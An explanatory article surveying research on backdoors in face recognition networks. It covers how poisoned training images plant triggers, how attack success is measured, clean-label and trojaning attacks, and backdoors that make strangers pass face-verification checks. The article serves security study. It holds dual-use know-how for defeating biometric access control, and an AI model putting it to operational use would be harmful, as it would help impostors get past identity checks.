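# Backdoors in face recognition networks: how triggers are planted and how sensitive they are to small changes

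## Face recognition networks, poisoned data and backdoors

Face recognition software identifies the person in a photograph or checks whether two photographs show the same person. Modern systems use neural networks trained on large collections of labelled faces. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into such a network and that appears only when the picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

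In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) examined a face recognition network with a backdoor. Other researchers had planted the backdoor by retraining a clean network on extra pictures that contained a small square. The retrained network could identify 2,622 people, and on ordinary photographs it was almost as accurate as the clean one. But when a volunteer at a webcam held a printed square beside their face, the network usually identified them as one particular person among the 2,622, regardless of who the volunteer was.

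### Naming faces and comparing faces

A neural network turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, by way of arithmetic that depends on a great many adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. The trainer feeds in labelled images, measures how far each output falls from its label with a formula called the loss, and lets an algorithm adjust the weights to bring the total loss down. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first papers on backdoors in neural networks, describe the aim in a form equivalent to this:

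Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F the network, Θ its weights and L the loss. Every image adds a term to the sum whether or not its label is correct, so mislabeled images affect the weights just as correctly labeled ones do. Attackers exploit this when they poison training data.

The simplest design is the identity classifier, which assigns a face to one of a fixed list of people seen in training. It outputs one number per person, which users read as a probability, and picks the person with the highest number. It also gives strangers a name from the list, unless the operator requires a minimum confidence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, accepted an answer only if its probability was above 0.85 and otherwise counted it as "not sure".

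A network that recognises only a fixed list of people is little use at an airport, where most travellers are new to it. Current systems therefore use a feature extractor, which turns a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as the face's coordinates. Training pushes pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people apart, and this also works for people who were never in the training data. The systems tested in *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) use embeddings of 512 numbers. The system stores one embedding, e₁, when a person enrols, computes another, e₂, when somebody later asks to be recognised, and declares a match if the distance between them is within a set limit, d(e₁, e₂) ≤ δ. Before the extractor runs, a detector finds the face, software straightens and crops it, and a liveness detector checks for a live person rather than a photo, screen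 or mask. Le Roux and colleagues criticise most backdoor research for studying identity classifiers, and for studying them in isolation. The criticism is fair, and this narrow focus limits how far many of the older results apply to systems in use.

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, separate two uses of the technology. One-to-one verification asks whether two images show the same person, as when a gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. One-to-many identification searches for a face in a gallery of enrolled people. In either use, a system that decides without a human reviewer needs a match threshold, the similarity score at which it says yes. (High similarity means a small distance between embeddings.)

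The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of these algorithms. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the usual error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Searching a gallery is harder than making a single comparison, because every enrolled face is another chance of error. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 100,000 people, roughly one search in ten for someone not enrolled would still return a false match, if the comparisons were independent. Operators of boarding gates and door locks therefore set strict thresholds,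 while police investigators can search without a threshold and review the closest candidates themselves.

A backdoor in a feature extractor lets an attacker cause a false match on demand. Every face recognition system produces some false matches, but normally nobody can choose when they happen.

### Measuring a backdoor

The attacker first chooses a target identity, the person the network should identify when the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues give the example of an employee whose face opens most of the doors in a building. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered or added. In their experiment, they added around 50 images to a set of about 600,000, fewer than one in ten thousand. The attack success rate, which is the share of images containing the trigger that produce the result the attacker wants, was above 90%.

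Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on images without a trigger, and an attacker has reason to keep it high. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a customer accepts a trained network only if it reaches a required accuracy on test images that the customer has withheld. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), attacks that used a single trigger had an average success rate of 99.19%, with a clean accuracy of 98.34%.

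An attack success rate means little on its own, though. Suppose that three identity classifiers take the same test, on 1,000 photographs of people who are not the target, first with the trigger pasted in and then without it. These figures are invented:

| Network | Named as the target, with trigger | Named as the target, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 (90%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| B | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
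| C | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The right-hand column shows the no-trigger rate, the share of images without a trigger that still get the attacker's result. All three networks have an attack success rate of 90%. In network A, the trigger accounts for nearly all of that rate. Network C shows no sign of a backdoor, because it gives nine people in ten the target's name with or without the trigger. In network B, the trigger has some effect, but at least 600 of the photographs would have got the attacker's result without it.

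Clean accuracy would expose network C if the photographs showed people on its list. But researchers also test backdoors on strangers. An identity classifier has no correct answer for a stranger, so those photographs don't count toward clean accuracy.

Pasquini and Böhme also tested a network that sorts faces into age ranges, with a backdoor meant to produce the answer "0 to 2 years". With the trigger intact, the attack success rate was a little under 85%. With the trigger completely covered, at least 40% of the faces were still classified as 0 to 2, so close to half of the apparent success did not depend on the trigger. The network had been right only about 55% of the time before the poisoning, and afterward almost all its mistakes fell on the target answer.

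For a feature extractor, the baseline is the rate at which the same people match without the trigger, and that rate depends on who they are. In one NIST example, one algorithm searching one gallery produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, partly because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women. A no-trigger rate measured on one group of volunteers may therefore be badly wrong for another.

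Some researchers use a stricter control and replace the trigger with something similar. Chen and colleagues measured how often the wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses, produced the target identity, and held that an effective attack should score 0%. The 2025 study of physically realizable triggers ran a comparable test on backdoors that need two triggers at once. These backdoors succeeded on 99.95% of images with both triggers and on 1.2% when either was missing. Together, the two figures are much better evidence of a working backdoor than the 99.95% alone.

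### Other ways to fool face recognition

Backdoors are a kind of poisoning attack, in which the attacker interferes with training. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the network receives later. The attacker has to plant the trigger during training and later include it in an input to the trained network.

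To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an honestly trained network and, without tampering with its training, works out a change to the image that makes the network answer wrongly. The change is often too small for a person to see. Gu and colleagues compare these inputs to bugs in a network that nobody has sabotaged. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with specially patterned glasses frames, but they had to design new ones for each wearer. Chen and colleagues used ordinary commercial glasses as a backdoor trigger, so anyone who knew the secret could wear the same pair. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because networks are supposed to treat some features of an image as special.

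Backdoors and adversarial examples can look alike in practice. Le Roux and colleagues tested a printed mask that gives different wearers similar embeddings, so an accomplice can enrol while wearing it and others can later wear it to pass as the accomplice. From the outside this looks just like a backdoor, but the mask is an adversarial example because its pattern exploits weaknesses already present in a network that nobody has tampered with.

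In a familiar presentation attack, someone shows the camera a mask, a printed photo or a screen. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017), an international standard, defines the term broadly, covering any object or human characteristic presented to the sensor in order to interfere with the system's policy. Under that definition, a person who holds up a physical trigger is also carrying out a presentation attack. A backdoor attack differs in that someone has already sabotaged the network. Defenders can't rely on a liveness detector to catch it, because the detector looks for fake faces and an attacker in trigger glasses is showing a real one.

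Face morphing corrupts the photo on record rather than the network. The attacker blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both and submits it for an identity document. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain that both people may then be able to use the same passport. The risk arises where applicants supply their own photos. Taking the photo under trusted conditions removes much of this risk but doesn't protect against a backdoor, which is in the software that reads the photo.

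### What an attacker controls

Studies of backdoors assume very different amounts of access, and their success rates are hard to compare without knowing how much.

In the attacks that need the least access, the attacker only adds some images to the training data. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data collection team who knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) assumed similarly limited access for triggers that people wear. Their attacker can add a few mislabelled images but has no other control over training. The attacker must also obtain photographs of people in the dataset wearing the object and be able to poison images of every identity, which would be hard for an outsider. An attacker who controls the labels can use a poison-label attack, which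 changes the labels of the altered images. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct but, according to NIST, typically need more poisoned images to work.

An attacker who runs the training can do far more. In Gu and colleagues' account, a dishonest contractor can add images, change the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the network has the structure the customer ordered and passes the accuracy check.

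The attacker may instead supply a finished network, which the customer downloads and adapts to a new task. The backdoor then has to survive the customer's retraining. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could. They retrained a backdoored network for American traffic signs on Swedish ones, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. More recently, Le Roux and colleagues reduced the access an attacker needs by putting backdoors into feature extractors through poisoned data alone. The one earlier attack of that type had also required changes to the loss function.

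Attackers seldom have as much control over the image that reaches the network as they had during training. The attacker can wear the trigger, but its size, angle and lighting depend on the camera and the room, and the software then crops, straightens and shrinks the picture. The feature extractors that Le Roux and colleagues tested receive a face 112 pixels across, so a sticker one-tenth as wide as the crop is about 11 pixels wide. Any difference between the trigger used in training and the one shown later is called a trigger mismatch.

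Pasquini and Böhme pointed out in 2020 that researchers had been testing backdoored face recognition with exactly the trigger used in training, as if the attacker could control every pixel. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) still found in *Lilith* that backdoor studies in general largely test the exact training trigger, or variations already covered by the training data or a preset range of changes. A 99% success rate for a pasted-in trigger therefore doesn't establish how well the trigger would work in front of a camera. The attacker also can't simply make the network respond to anything that resembles the trigger. If any dark glasses activate the backdoor, the network will also misidentify innocent people who happen to wear them, which may raise suspicion.

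## How poisoned training images plant a trigger

Gu and colleagues published the basic method in August 2017. The attacker takes some training images, copies the trigger onto them, changes their labels to the target and trains the network in the ordinary way. They first tested it on handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When they trained the network to misread one digit as another, it did so on at least 99.91% of the marked digits, and its error rate on unmarked digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. They then pasted a yellow square, bomb or flower onto images of stop signs, and the network read more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs.

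In December 2017, Chen and colleagues applied the method to face recognition, with an attacker who can add training images but does not train the network. To plant a trigger in an identity classifier, the attacker collects photographs of various people, adds the same pair of glasses to each, and labels them all with the name of an employee whose face unlocks the doors.

### Inserting the trigger

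Adding a trigger to an image is a weighted average of two pictures. With its terms gathered, the formula that Le Roux and colleagues use is:

x′ = (1 − αM) · x + αM · T

Here x is the original image, T is the picture of the trigger and x′ is the poisoned image. The mask M is 1 at every pixel the trigger occupies and 0 elsewhere. The opacity α runs from 0, where the trigger is invisible, to 1, where it is solid. The image does not change outside the mask. The mask covers one area for a patch trigger and the whole image for a diffuse trigger.

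Take one pixel of skin with a red value of 200, a green value of 150 and a blue value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The trigger is a pair of purple sunglasses, whose lens at that point has the values 90, 40 and 160. At an opacity of 0.2 the poisoned pixel is:

- red: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 200 = 178
- green: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 150 = 128
- blue: 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 120 = 128

The result is a slightly darker, pinker patch of skin, which someone skimming thousands of photographs could easily miss. At an opacity of 1, the pixel takes the lens's values and is plainly purple. Chen and colleagues exploited this difference by poisoning the training set with faint glasses and testing the network with solid ones.

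### Why one training run learns both tasks

Wenger and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training objective as two sums. With n clean images and m poisoned ones, training looks for the weights Θ that minimise:

Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ) + Σⱼ L(F(x′ⱼ; Θ), zₜ)

The first sum is the clean loss, over ordinary images xᵢ with their correct labels zᵢ. The second is the attack loss, over poisoned images x′ⱼ that all carry the target's label zₜ.

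Even when m is tiny, the attack loss can be large enough to matter. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. An image the network has learned well, with p = 0.99, adds about 0.01 to the total. A poisoned image whose label still has a very low probability, p = 0.0001, adds about 9.2, as much as some 900 well-learned images. Weight adjustments also depend most on the images the network gets wrong, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

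Linking the trigger to the target's name is much easier for the network than memorising each poisoned face separately, because it lowers the loss on every poisoned image at once. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports measurements of this effect, in which the weight changes from poisoned images agree with one another much more closely than those from clean images. This is probably because the poisoned images all lead to one class.

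The trigger is often the first thing a network learns. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. But *BackdoorBench* reports cases in which networks learned Gu and colleagues' trigger more slowly than the clean images and the attack still had a high success rate.

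*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) used a network with an extra branch that favours shortcuts. At first, the training signal was the same size in both branches, for poisoned and clean images alike. Within six passes, the signal from poisoned images was more than 20 times as large in the shortcut branch as in the other branch for Gu and colleagues' attack, and more than 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. The signal from clean images stayed about equal in both branches.

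Clean accuracy barely changes because ordinary images don't activate the new behaviour. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner holding their trigger was dark in every normal digit. Suppose a network adds up weighted pixel values, and poisoning changes only the weight on that corner. The corner is zero in a normal digit, so the new weight adds nothing and the output stays the same. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves this in general for linear models: if clean data never vary in some direction, an attacker can use that direction without changing any prediction on clean data.

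Photographs of faces have no corner that is always dark, so some interference is possible. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a reason why this interference stays small. In a simplified model with two classes, a small amount of poisoning moves the boundary between them away from one class and toward the other. To a first approximation, the accuracy lost on one class cancels the accuracy gained on the other. The result assumes that the trigger has nothing in common with the features that separate the classes. A face network with thousands of identities is much more complicated, but the experiments on faces mostly agree with the theory.

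### The first attacks on face recognition

Chen and colleagues trained a nine-layer network called DeepID on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. When trained without poisoned images, the network identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. They made their poisoned images from photographs outside the training set because they assumed the attacker could not see that set.

The simplest attack tested used a whole photograph as the trigger. The researchers made five copies of one man's photograph, added slight random noise to each, and labelled them as a specific woman in the dataset. After training, the network identified every new noisy copy of the photograph as that woman. The same happened in all ten repetitions with randomly chosen photographs and targets. Five images were enough to plant the backdoor, but only near-copies of the chosen photograph trigger it.

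Planting a trigger pattern that works on anyone's face took more poisoned images. The table shows some results for patterns that Chen and colleagues blended in digitally.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Opacity in training | Opacity in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image | 115 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 115 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% |
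| Random noise over the whole image | 115 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | 0.2 | 1 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large size | 57 | 0.2 | 1 | 7.25% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium size | 115 | 0.2 | 1 | 22.13% |

The choice of glasses made a large difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the purple sunglasses did better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tried exceeded 90%.

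Comparing these numbers with the dataset's 600,000 images understates how much poisoning the attack needs. The dataset held about 470 images per person on average, so adding 57 poisoned ones would make them roughly a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name. The training software also drew 90 images for every person in each pass, so about ten of a typical target's 90 would have carried the trigger. An attacker whose target already has thousands of clean photographs might need many more poisoned images.

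Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% in all the experiments with digital glasses. In the blended-pattern tests, it fell furthest, to 95.59%, when the training set included 1,154 images with an almost invisible Hello Kitty. These images were in effect nearly ordinary faces labeled with the wrong name.

Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses, with five friends each posing at five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses. Poisoning with digitally edited pictures alone was not enough, so the researchers also added the 20 photographs of four friends in the glasses and tested on the fifth friend. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave 100% success for two of the friends, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned images, success for the hardest cases was 20%, or one photograph out of five. Chen and colleagues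 call this a severe threat to security-sensitive systems. The results show that a physical trigger can work, but five photographs per person are too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Leaving the labels correct

All these attacks are poison-label attacks (many papers call them dirty-label), in which each poisoned picture carries the wrong name, and a defender might use that error to find them. Turner and colleagues tested this on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 of the poisoned images. The images showed things like birds and frogs, so a reviewer could confirm a wrong label at a glance. This would often be harder with face data, because the reviewer would have to notice that a photograph filed under one stranger's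 name shows a different stranger.

A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to pictures that really show the target, so the labels are correct. But the network can already recognise the target in those pictures, so it relies little on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried this with Gu and colleagues' trigger, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the classes they tested, even with a quarter of the class's images poisoned. They solved this by first making the poisoned pictures harder to classify, either by mixing in features of another class or by adding the small changes used for adversarial examples. A person would still agree with the labels, but the network could now learn the trigger more easily than the target's own features.

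More recent attacks don't need that preparation. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern that would stand out most from the normal variation in photographs. Assuming that neighbouring pixels are usually alike, that pattern is a fine checkerboard that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel. They added it to 20 correctly labelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. The attack success rate reached 95.72%. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) supports this choice of pattern with a theory of simple classifiers, in which a trigger works best along directions where clean data vary least.

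Twenty images are 0.04% of that training set, so the old rule that clean-label attacks need more poisoned images does not always hold. However, an attacker probably could not present a one-pixel checkerboard to a camera, because the slightest blur would erase it.

### Retraining a finished network

Poisoned images have the most influence when the network trains from scratch, since they can then affect every layer. Chen and colleagues also tested a case where the images had much less influence, training only the last layer of VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had already trained on clean faces. The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, so the result depended heavily on the trigger. One Hello Kitty attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70% success, whereas 230 had reached 95.70% on DeepID. Random noise became easier to plant,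 with 11 images enough for 99.86% success. Presumably the existing layers already reacted strongly to noise, but Chen and colleagues did not investigate this.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, designed the trigger around such existing reactions. Their attacker has a finished copy of VGG-Face and none of the photographs it was trained on. The attack has three stages:

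1. The attacker picks a shape and position for the trigger and chooses one neuron, a single unit inside the network, that has strong connections to the layer before it. A search then adjusts the colours within the shape until that neuron responds as strongly as possible. In one example its output went from 0 to 107.
2. The attacker makes substitutes for the missing training images. A similar search starts from an average face and alters it until the network confidently gives it a particular person's name, and the attacker repeats this for everyone on the list. The pictures mostly don't look like the people concerned, but they work as training data.
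3. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of substitutes. The plain one keeps its person's name, and the one with the trigger gets the target's. The plain pictures supply the clean loss in the joint objective, and the others supply the attack loss.

With an Apple logo trigger that covered 7% of the picture, the attack success rate was 95.5% for people the network was trained to recognize and 100% for other people. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. Liu and colleagues say the attack takes less than a day, but their timings for this network add up to more than three and a half days, most of which went to making the substitute faces.

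The choice of neuron mattered a great deal. When the researchers picked one at random, the search could not raise its output at all, and the success rate on known people was 47.4%, against 91.6% for a neuron chosen by their method. Clean accuracy was also much worse. They had also tried using an arbitrary logo as the trigger and strengthening the connections of whichever neurons reacted to it, but the success rate was only 64%, with a clean accuracy of 65%. They explain that an arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly, so the retraining has to make large changes that damage normal recognition.

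Wenger and colleagues planted backdoors in pre-trained face networks by retraining the last two layers. Six of the seven everyday objects they used as triggers worked more than 90% of the time, although the team had to poison 15–25% of the training images. Liu and colleagues' earlier conclusion that arbitrary triggers can hardly work is therefore true at most for an attacker who has no real photographs to train with.

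### What the network has learned

The poisoned images train the network to link a pattern directly to a name, so the pattern works even without a face. When Chen and colleagues gave their networks the Hello Kitty picture or the random noise alone, the networks always output the target's name.

A face that the network has learned to recognize competes with the trigger, which is probably why Liu and colleagues' attack worked better on strangers. With the badly chosen neuron, for example, its success rate was 99.7% on strangers and 47.4% on known people. Testing only on strangers can therefore overstate how well a backdoor works.

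Gu and colleagues looked for the shortcut inside their networks. In the digit network, some filters in the first layer had become detectors for the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer, the final layer to scan the image for visual features, responded only when the trigger was present. These neurons stayed active after retraining on Swedish signs, and the trigger then cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Gu and colleagues also reported a larger drop of about 25%, but only after multiplying the neurons' input weights by 20, which lowered accuracy on clean images by several points.

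*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the shortcut as a direction in the network's feature space. To find it, a researcher averages the features of many clean images, does the same for those images with the trigger added, and subtracts the first average from the second. The trigger moves an image's features along this direction until the network identifies the image as the target. On this account, any other pattern that moves the features far enough in the same direction should also activate the backdoor, and an altered trigger should fail if it moves them too little.

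The network can learn the trigger without learning to recognise glasses. In a digital attack, every poisoned image contains the same picture of the same pair, so the network can rely on whatever those images share, such as a purple tint or an edge across the nose. Chen and colleagues needed real photographs in the training set, which suggests that pasted glasses had not taught the network to recognise the object itself. Yet the shortcut can tolerate some change. Gu and colleagues trained a network on pasted yellow squares, then photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. However, they tested only one photograph, and a plain yellow square looks much the same on paper as on a screen.

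## Backdoors in networks that compare faces

A trigger in an identity classifier succeeds if it gives the target identity the highest score. A feature extractor outputs embeddings rather than scores for a list of identities, so the trigger has to make two people's embeddings similar enough to pass the match threshold, even if neither person was in the training data.

Suppose a face with the trigger has a similarity of 0.3 to the target and 0.2 to everyone else. A classifier would name the target, because 0.3 is the highest score. A system that requires 0.5 for a match would reject it. A backdoor that always works in a classifier may therefore fail when the same network compares faces.

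For years, few researchers tested backdoors on networks that compare faces. In *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) listed eight earlier attacks, only one of which had been fully tested on a network that compares embeddings. That attack tampered with enrolment photographs, not the training data. Unnervik also found embedding extractors harder to work with than classifiers, because they learn more slowly and need more careful tuning.

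### How an extractor learns to compare faces

Most modern systems compare embeddings by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction matters. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

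Training uses a temporary last layer. As Le Roux and colleagues describe it, this layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, and a person's score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the embedding. When training ends, the trainer removes the layer and keeps the extractor.

With an ordinary classification loss, the network has little left to gain once the right person's score is clearly the highest. That is good enough for naming people on a list, but it can leave each person's photographs too loosely grouped for comparing strangers. Large-margin losses deal with this by handicapping the right answer during training. For an image of person y, the loss is:

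L = −ln [ exp(s·a) / (exp(s·a) + Σⱼ exp(s·cos φⱼ)) ]

The sum runs over everyone except y, φⱼ is the angle to person j's direction, and s is a scaling factor. The term a contains the handicap. ArcFace, a widely used large-margin loss, adds a margin m to the angle, so a = cos(φᵧ + m). CosFace, also common, subtracts the margin from the cosine, so a = cos φᵧ − m.

A face might be 40° from its own person's direction and 60° from the only other person's. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so the right person already scores higher. With s = 64 and no margin, the loss is practically zero and training on this face barely changes the network. A typical ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, lowers the right person's score to cos 69°, or 0.36, which puts the wrong person ahead and raises the loss to 8.7. A CosFace margin of 0.35 lowers the score to 0.42 and gives a loss of 5.4. With ArcFace, the face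 has to come within about 31° of its own person's direction before the right person leads again.

Poisoned images go through the same loss, so if an attacker labels many faces that carry the trigger as one person, the margin pushes them all close to that person's direction, and so close to one another. The training that makes an extractor work well on people who weren't in the training data probably also helps an attacker plant a backdoor that works on them.

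### Whom the trigger matches

An attacker could want several different false matches. In a one-to-one backdoor, one particular attacker who shows the trigger matches one particular victim.

An all-to-one backdoor makes any two people match when both wear the trigger. The attack needs an insider who is entitled to enrol and wears the trigger in the enrolment photograph. Anyone else who wears the trigger can then pass as the insider.

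With a master face backdoor, the attacker needs no insider, because a face with the trigger matches many people who enrolled normally.

A toy example with embeddings of three numbers shows why the master face is much harder to achieve. The insider's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the attacker's is (0.6, −0.8, 0), so their similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The backdoored network adds (0, 0, 2) to the embedding of any face with the trigger, and the match threshold is 0.5.

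| Comparison | Similarity | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Insider and attacker, neither with the trigger | 0 | No |
| Insider and attacker, both with the trigger | 0.80 | Yes |
| Insider with the trigger, attacker without it | 0 | No |
| Insider with the trigger, insider without it | 0.45 | No |

The trigger adds the same large component to both faces, and that component outweighs the differences between them. A trigger that adds a component of size t gives these two people a similarity of t²/(1 + t²). Halving t from 2 to 1 lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.50, which only just passes, and halving t again lowers the similarity to 0.20. In this example the insider also stops matching their own bare face, so they would have to wear the trigger every day.

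A master face's embedding has to be close to the embeddings of different people, which point in different directions. If those embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the squares of its cosine similarities to them add up to at most 1. It can therefore match at most four people with a threshold of 0.5, and at most eleven with a threshold of 0.3. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so a master face can match more people where they are crowded together, but a gallery may hold thousands of people.

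### One attacker and one victim

Unnervik planted one-to-one backdoors in the FaceNet extractor, using about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. He copied the photographs of one person in the training set, the impostor, added a trigger such as a small checkerboard to the copies, and labelled them with the victim's name. The poisoned images made up less than 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 86%.

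Both the impostor and the victim were in the training data. An attacker using this method has to choose the victim before training begins and get poisoned pictures of the impostor into the training set. Le Roux and colleagues therefore class such attacks as closed-set, even though the network compares embeddings.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, made two chosen people match without poisoning any data. The attacker multiplies the last layer of weights in a trained extractor by a matrix calculated from photographs of the two people. A matrix that removes the direction in which their average embeddings differ would make them match. After the edit, the network classified photographs of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05%, which is plausible because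 removing one direction would leave 511 of the embedding's 512 dimensions.

The two people's own faces serve as the triggers, with no added pattern, and either person can pass as the other. Editing the last layer looks like the fine-tuning that many developers do, so an attacker could download a public network, alter it and upload it again as an improved version. Zehavi and colleagues also used the method in reverse, editing networks to stop recognising a chosen celebrity. For each of ten celebrities, the edited network failed to match two photographs of that person at least 97% of the time.

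### A face that matches everyone

Guo, Tondi and Barni came closest to a working master face backdoor in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021). The trigger is the attacker's own face, which the network matches with anyone else's, even if the victim enrols long after the attack. The attacker has to control the training, but a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for a high success rate.

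This result depends on the design of the network, however. Guo and colleagues attacked a Siamese network, which passes two photographs through the same extractor and sends both embeddings to further layers that decide whether they match. They kept the extractor fixed and planted the backdoor by training only the later layers, which can learn a rule such as accepting any pair that includes the attacker's face. A system that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such layers to train, so a backdoor would have to make the attacker's embedding close to everyone's at once.

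Other researchers had tried to make master faces without modifying the network. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that those faces worked only on outdated systems and did no better than a random stranger's face against modern ones. Paik and colleagues improved on this by sending queries to the commercial service that the target system relies on and building a set of faces to try one after another. Within 30 attempts, their faces were up to 9.5 times as likely to succeed as random ones. The chance of success is still small. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, thirty random faces would succeed about 0.03% of the time, and 9.5 times that is less than 0.3%.

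Le Roux and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could work better on extractors with large-margin training. In one version, they added the trigger to random photographs and shuffled the names. In another, they kept the names unchanged and added a loss term that pulled the embeddings of images with the trigger toward those of clean images.

Neither version worked well. The highest success rate, 15.2%, came from GhostFaceNetV2 with a faint wave over the whole face as the trigger, on a test set that compares frontal photographs with profiles. The same network's rate was 0.9% on an easier test set. The other four architectures never exceeded 6.3%. GhostFaceNetV2 was also among the least accurate extractors on clean faces, so some of the 15.2% is probably ordinary error.

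Shuffling the names produced an all-to-one backdoor instead of the intended master face. In three architectures, faces with the trigger matched ordinary people 0.1% of the time or less. But when Le Roux and colleagues gave both faces the trigger, the networks trained on shuffled names matched them at least 95.5% of the time. This is probably because a photograph with the trigger could carry any name, so the network lowered its loss most by placing all such faces in one spot, far from all other faces.

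### Two people with the same trigger

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tried to apply standard classifier backdoors to face comparison. The attacks worked when the networks acted as classifiers but did badly when the same networks compared embeddings. Clean performance also suffered. With glasses, a hat or a red square as the trigger, the networks rejected more than a third of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, which no operator would accept.

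Voth and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training loss as well as the data. An earlier bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), describes the new loss as the sum of a term that rewards normal behaviour when the trigger is absent and a term that rewards the attacker's result when it is present. These terms resemble the clean loss and attack loss of an ordinary poisoning attack, except that the attacker has to control the training itself.

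Le Roux and colleagues then showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. They took clean extractors of five architectures and trained each for another 70 passes through a poisoned dataset. The patch trigger was a square of random noise 15 pixels wide in the corner of a 112-pixel face, and the diffuse trigger was the faint wave. In the poison-label version, they added the trigger to 5% of the training images and labelled all of those images as the same person. With either trigger, every architecture then matched 100% of pairs of different people who both carried it, on all seven test sets.

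This seems to contradict Voth and colleagues' finding that ordinary poisoning fails. The number of people in the training data may explain the difference. Voth and colleagues' classifiers were trained on between 5 and 100 people, far too few for a good extractor, and the damage to clean performance fits that explanation. Le Roux and colleagues trained on MS1MV2, a public collection of about 5.8 million photographs of some 85,000 people. Neither team varied only the number of people on that scale, so this explanation remains a guess.

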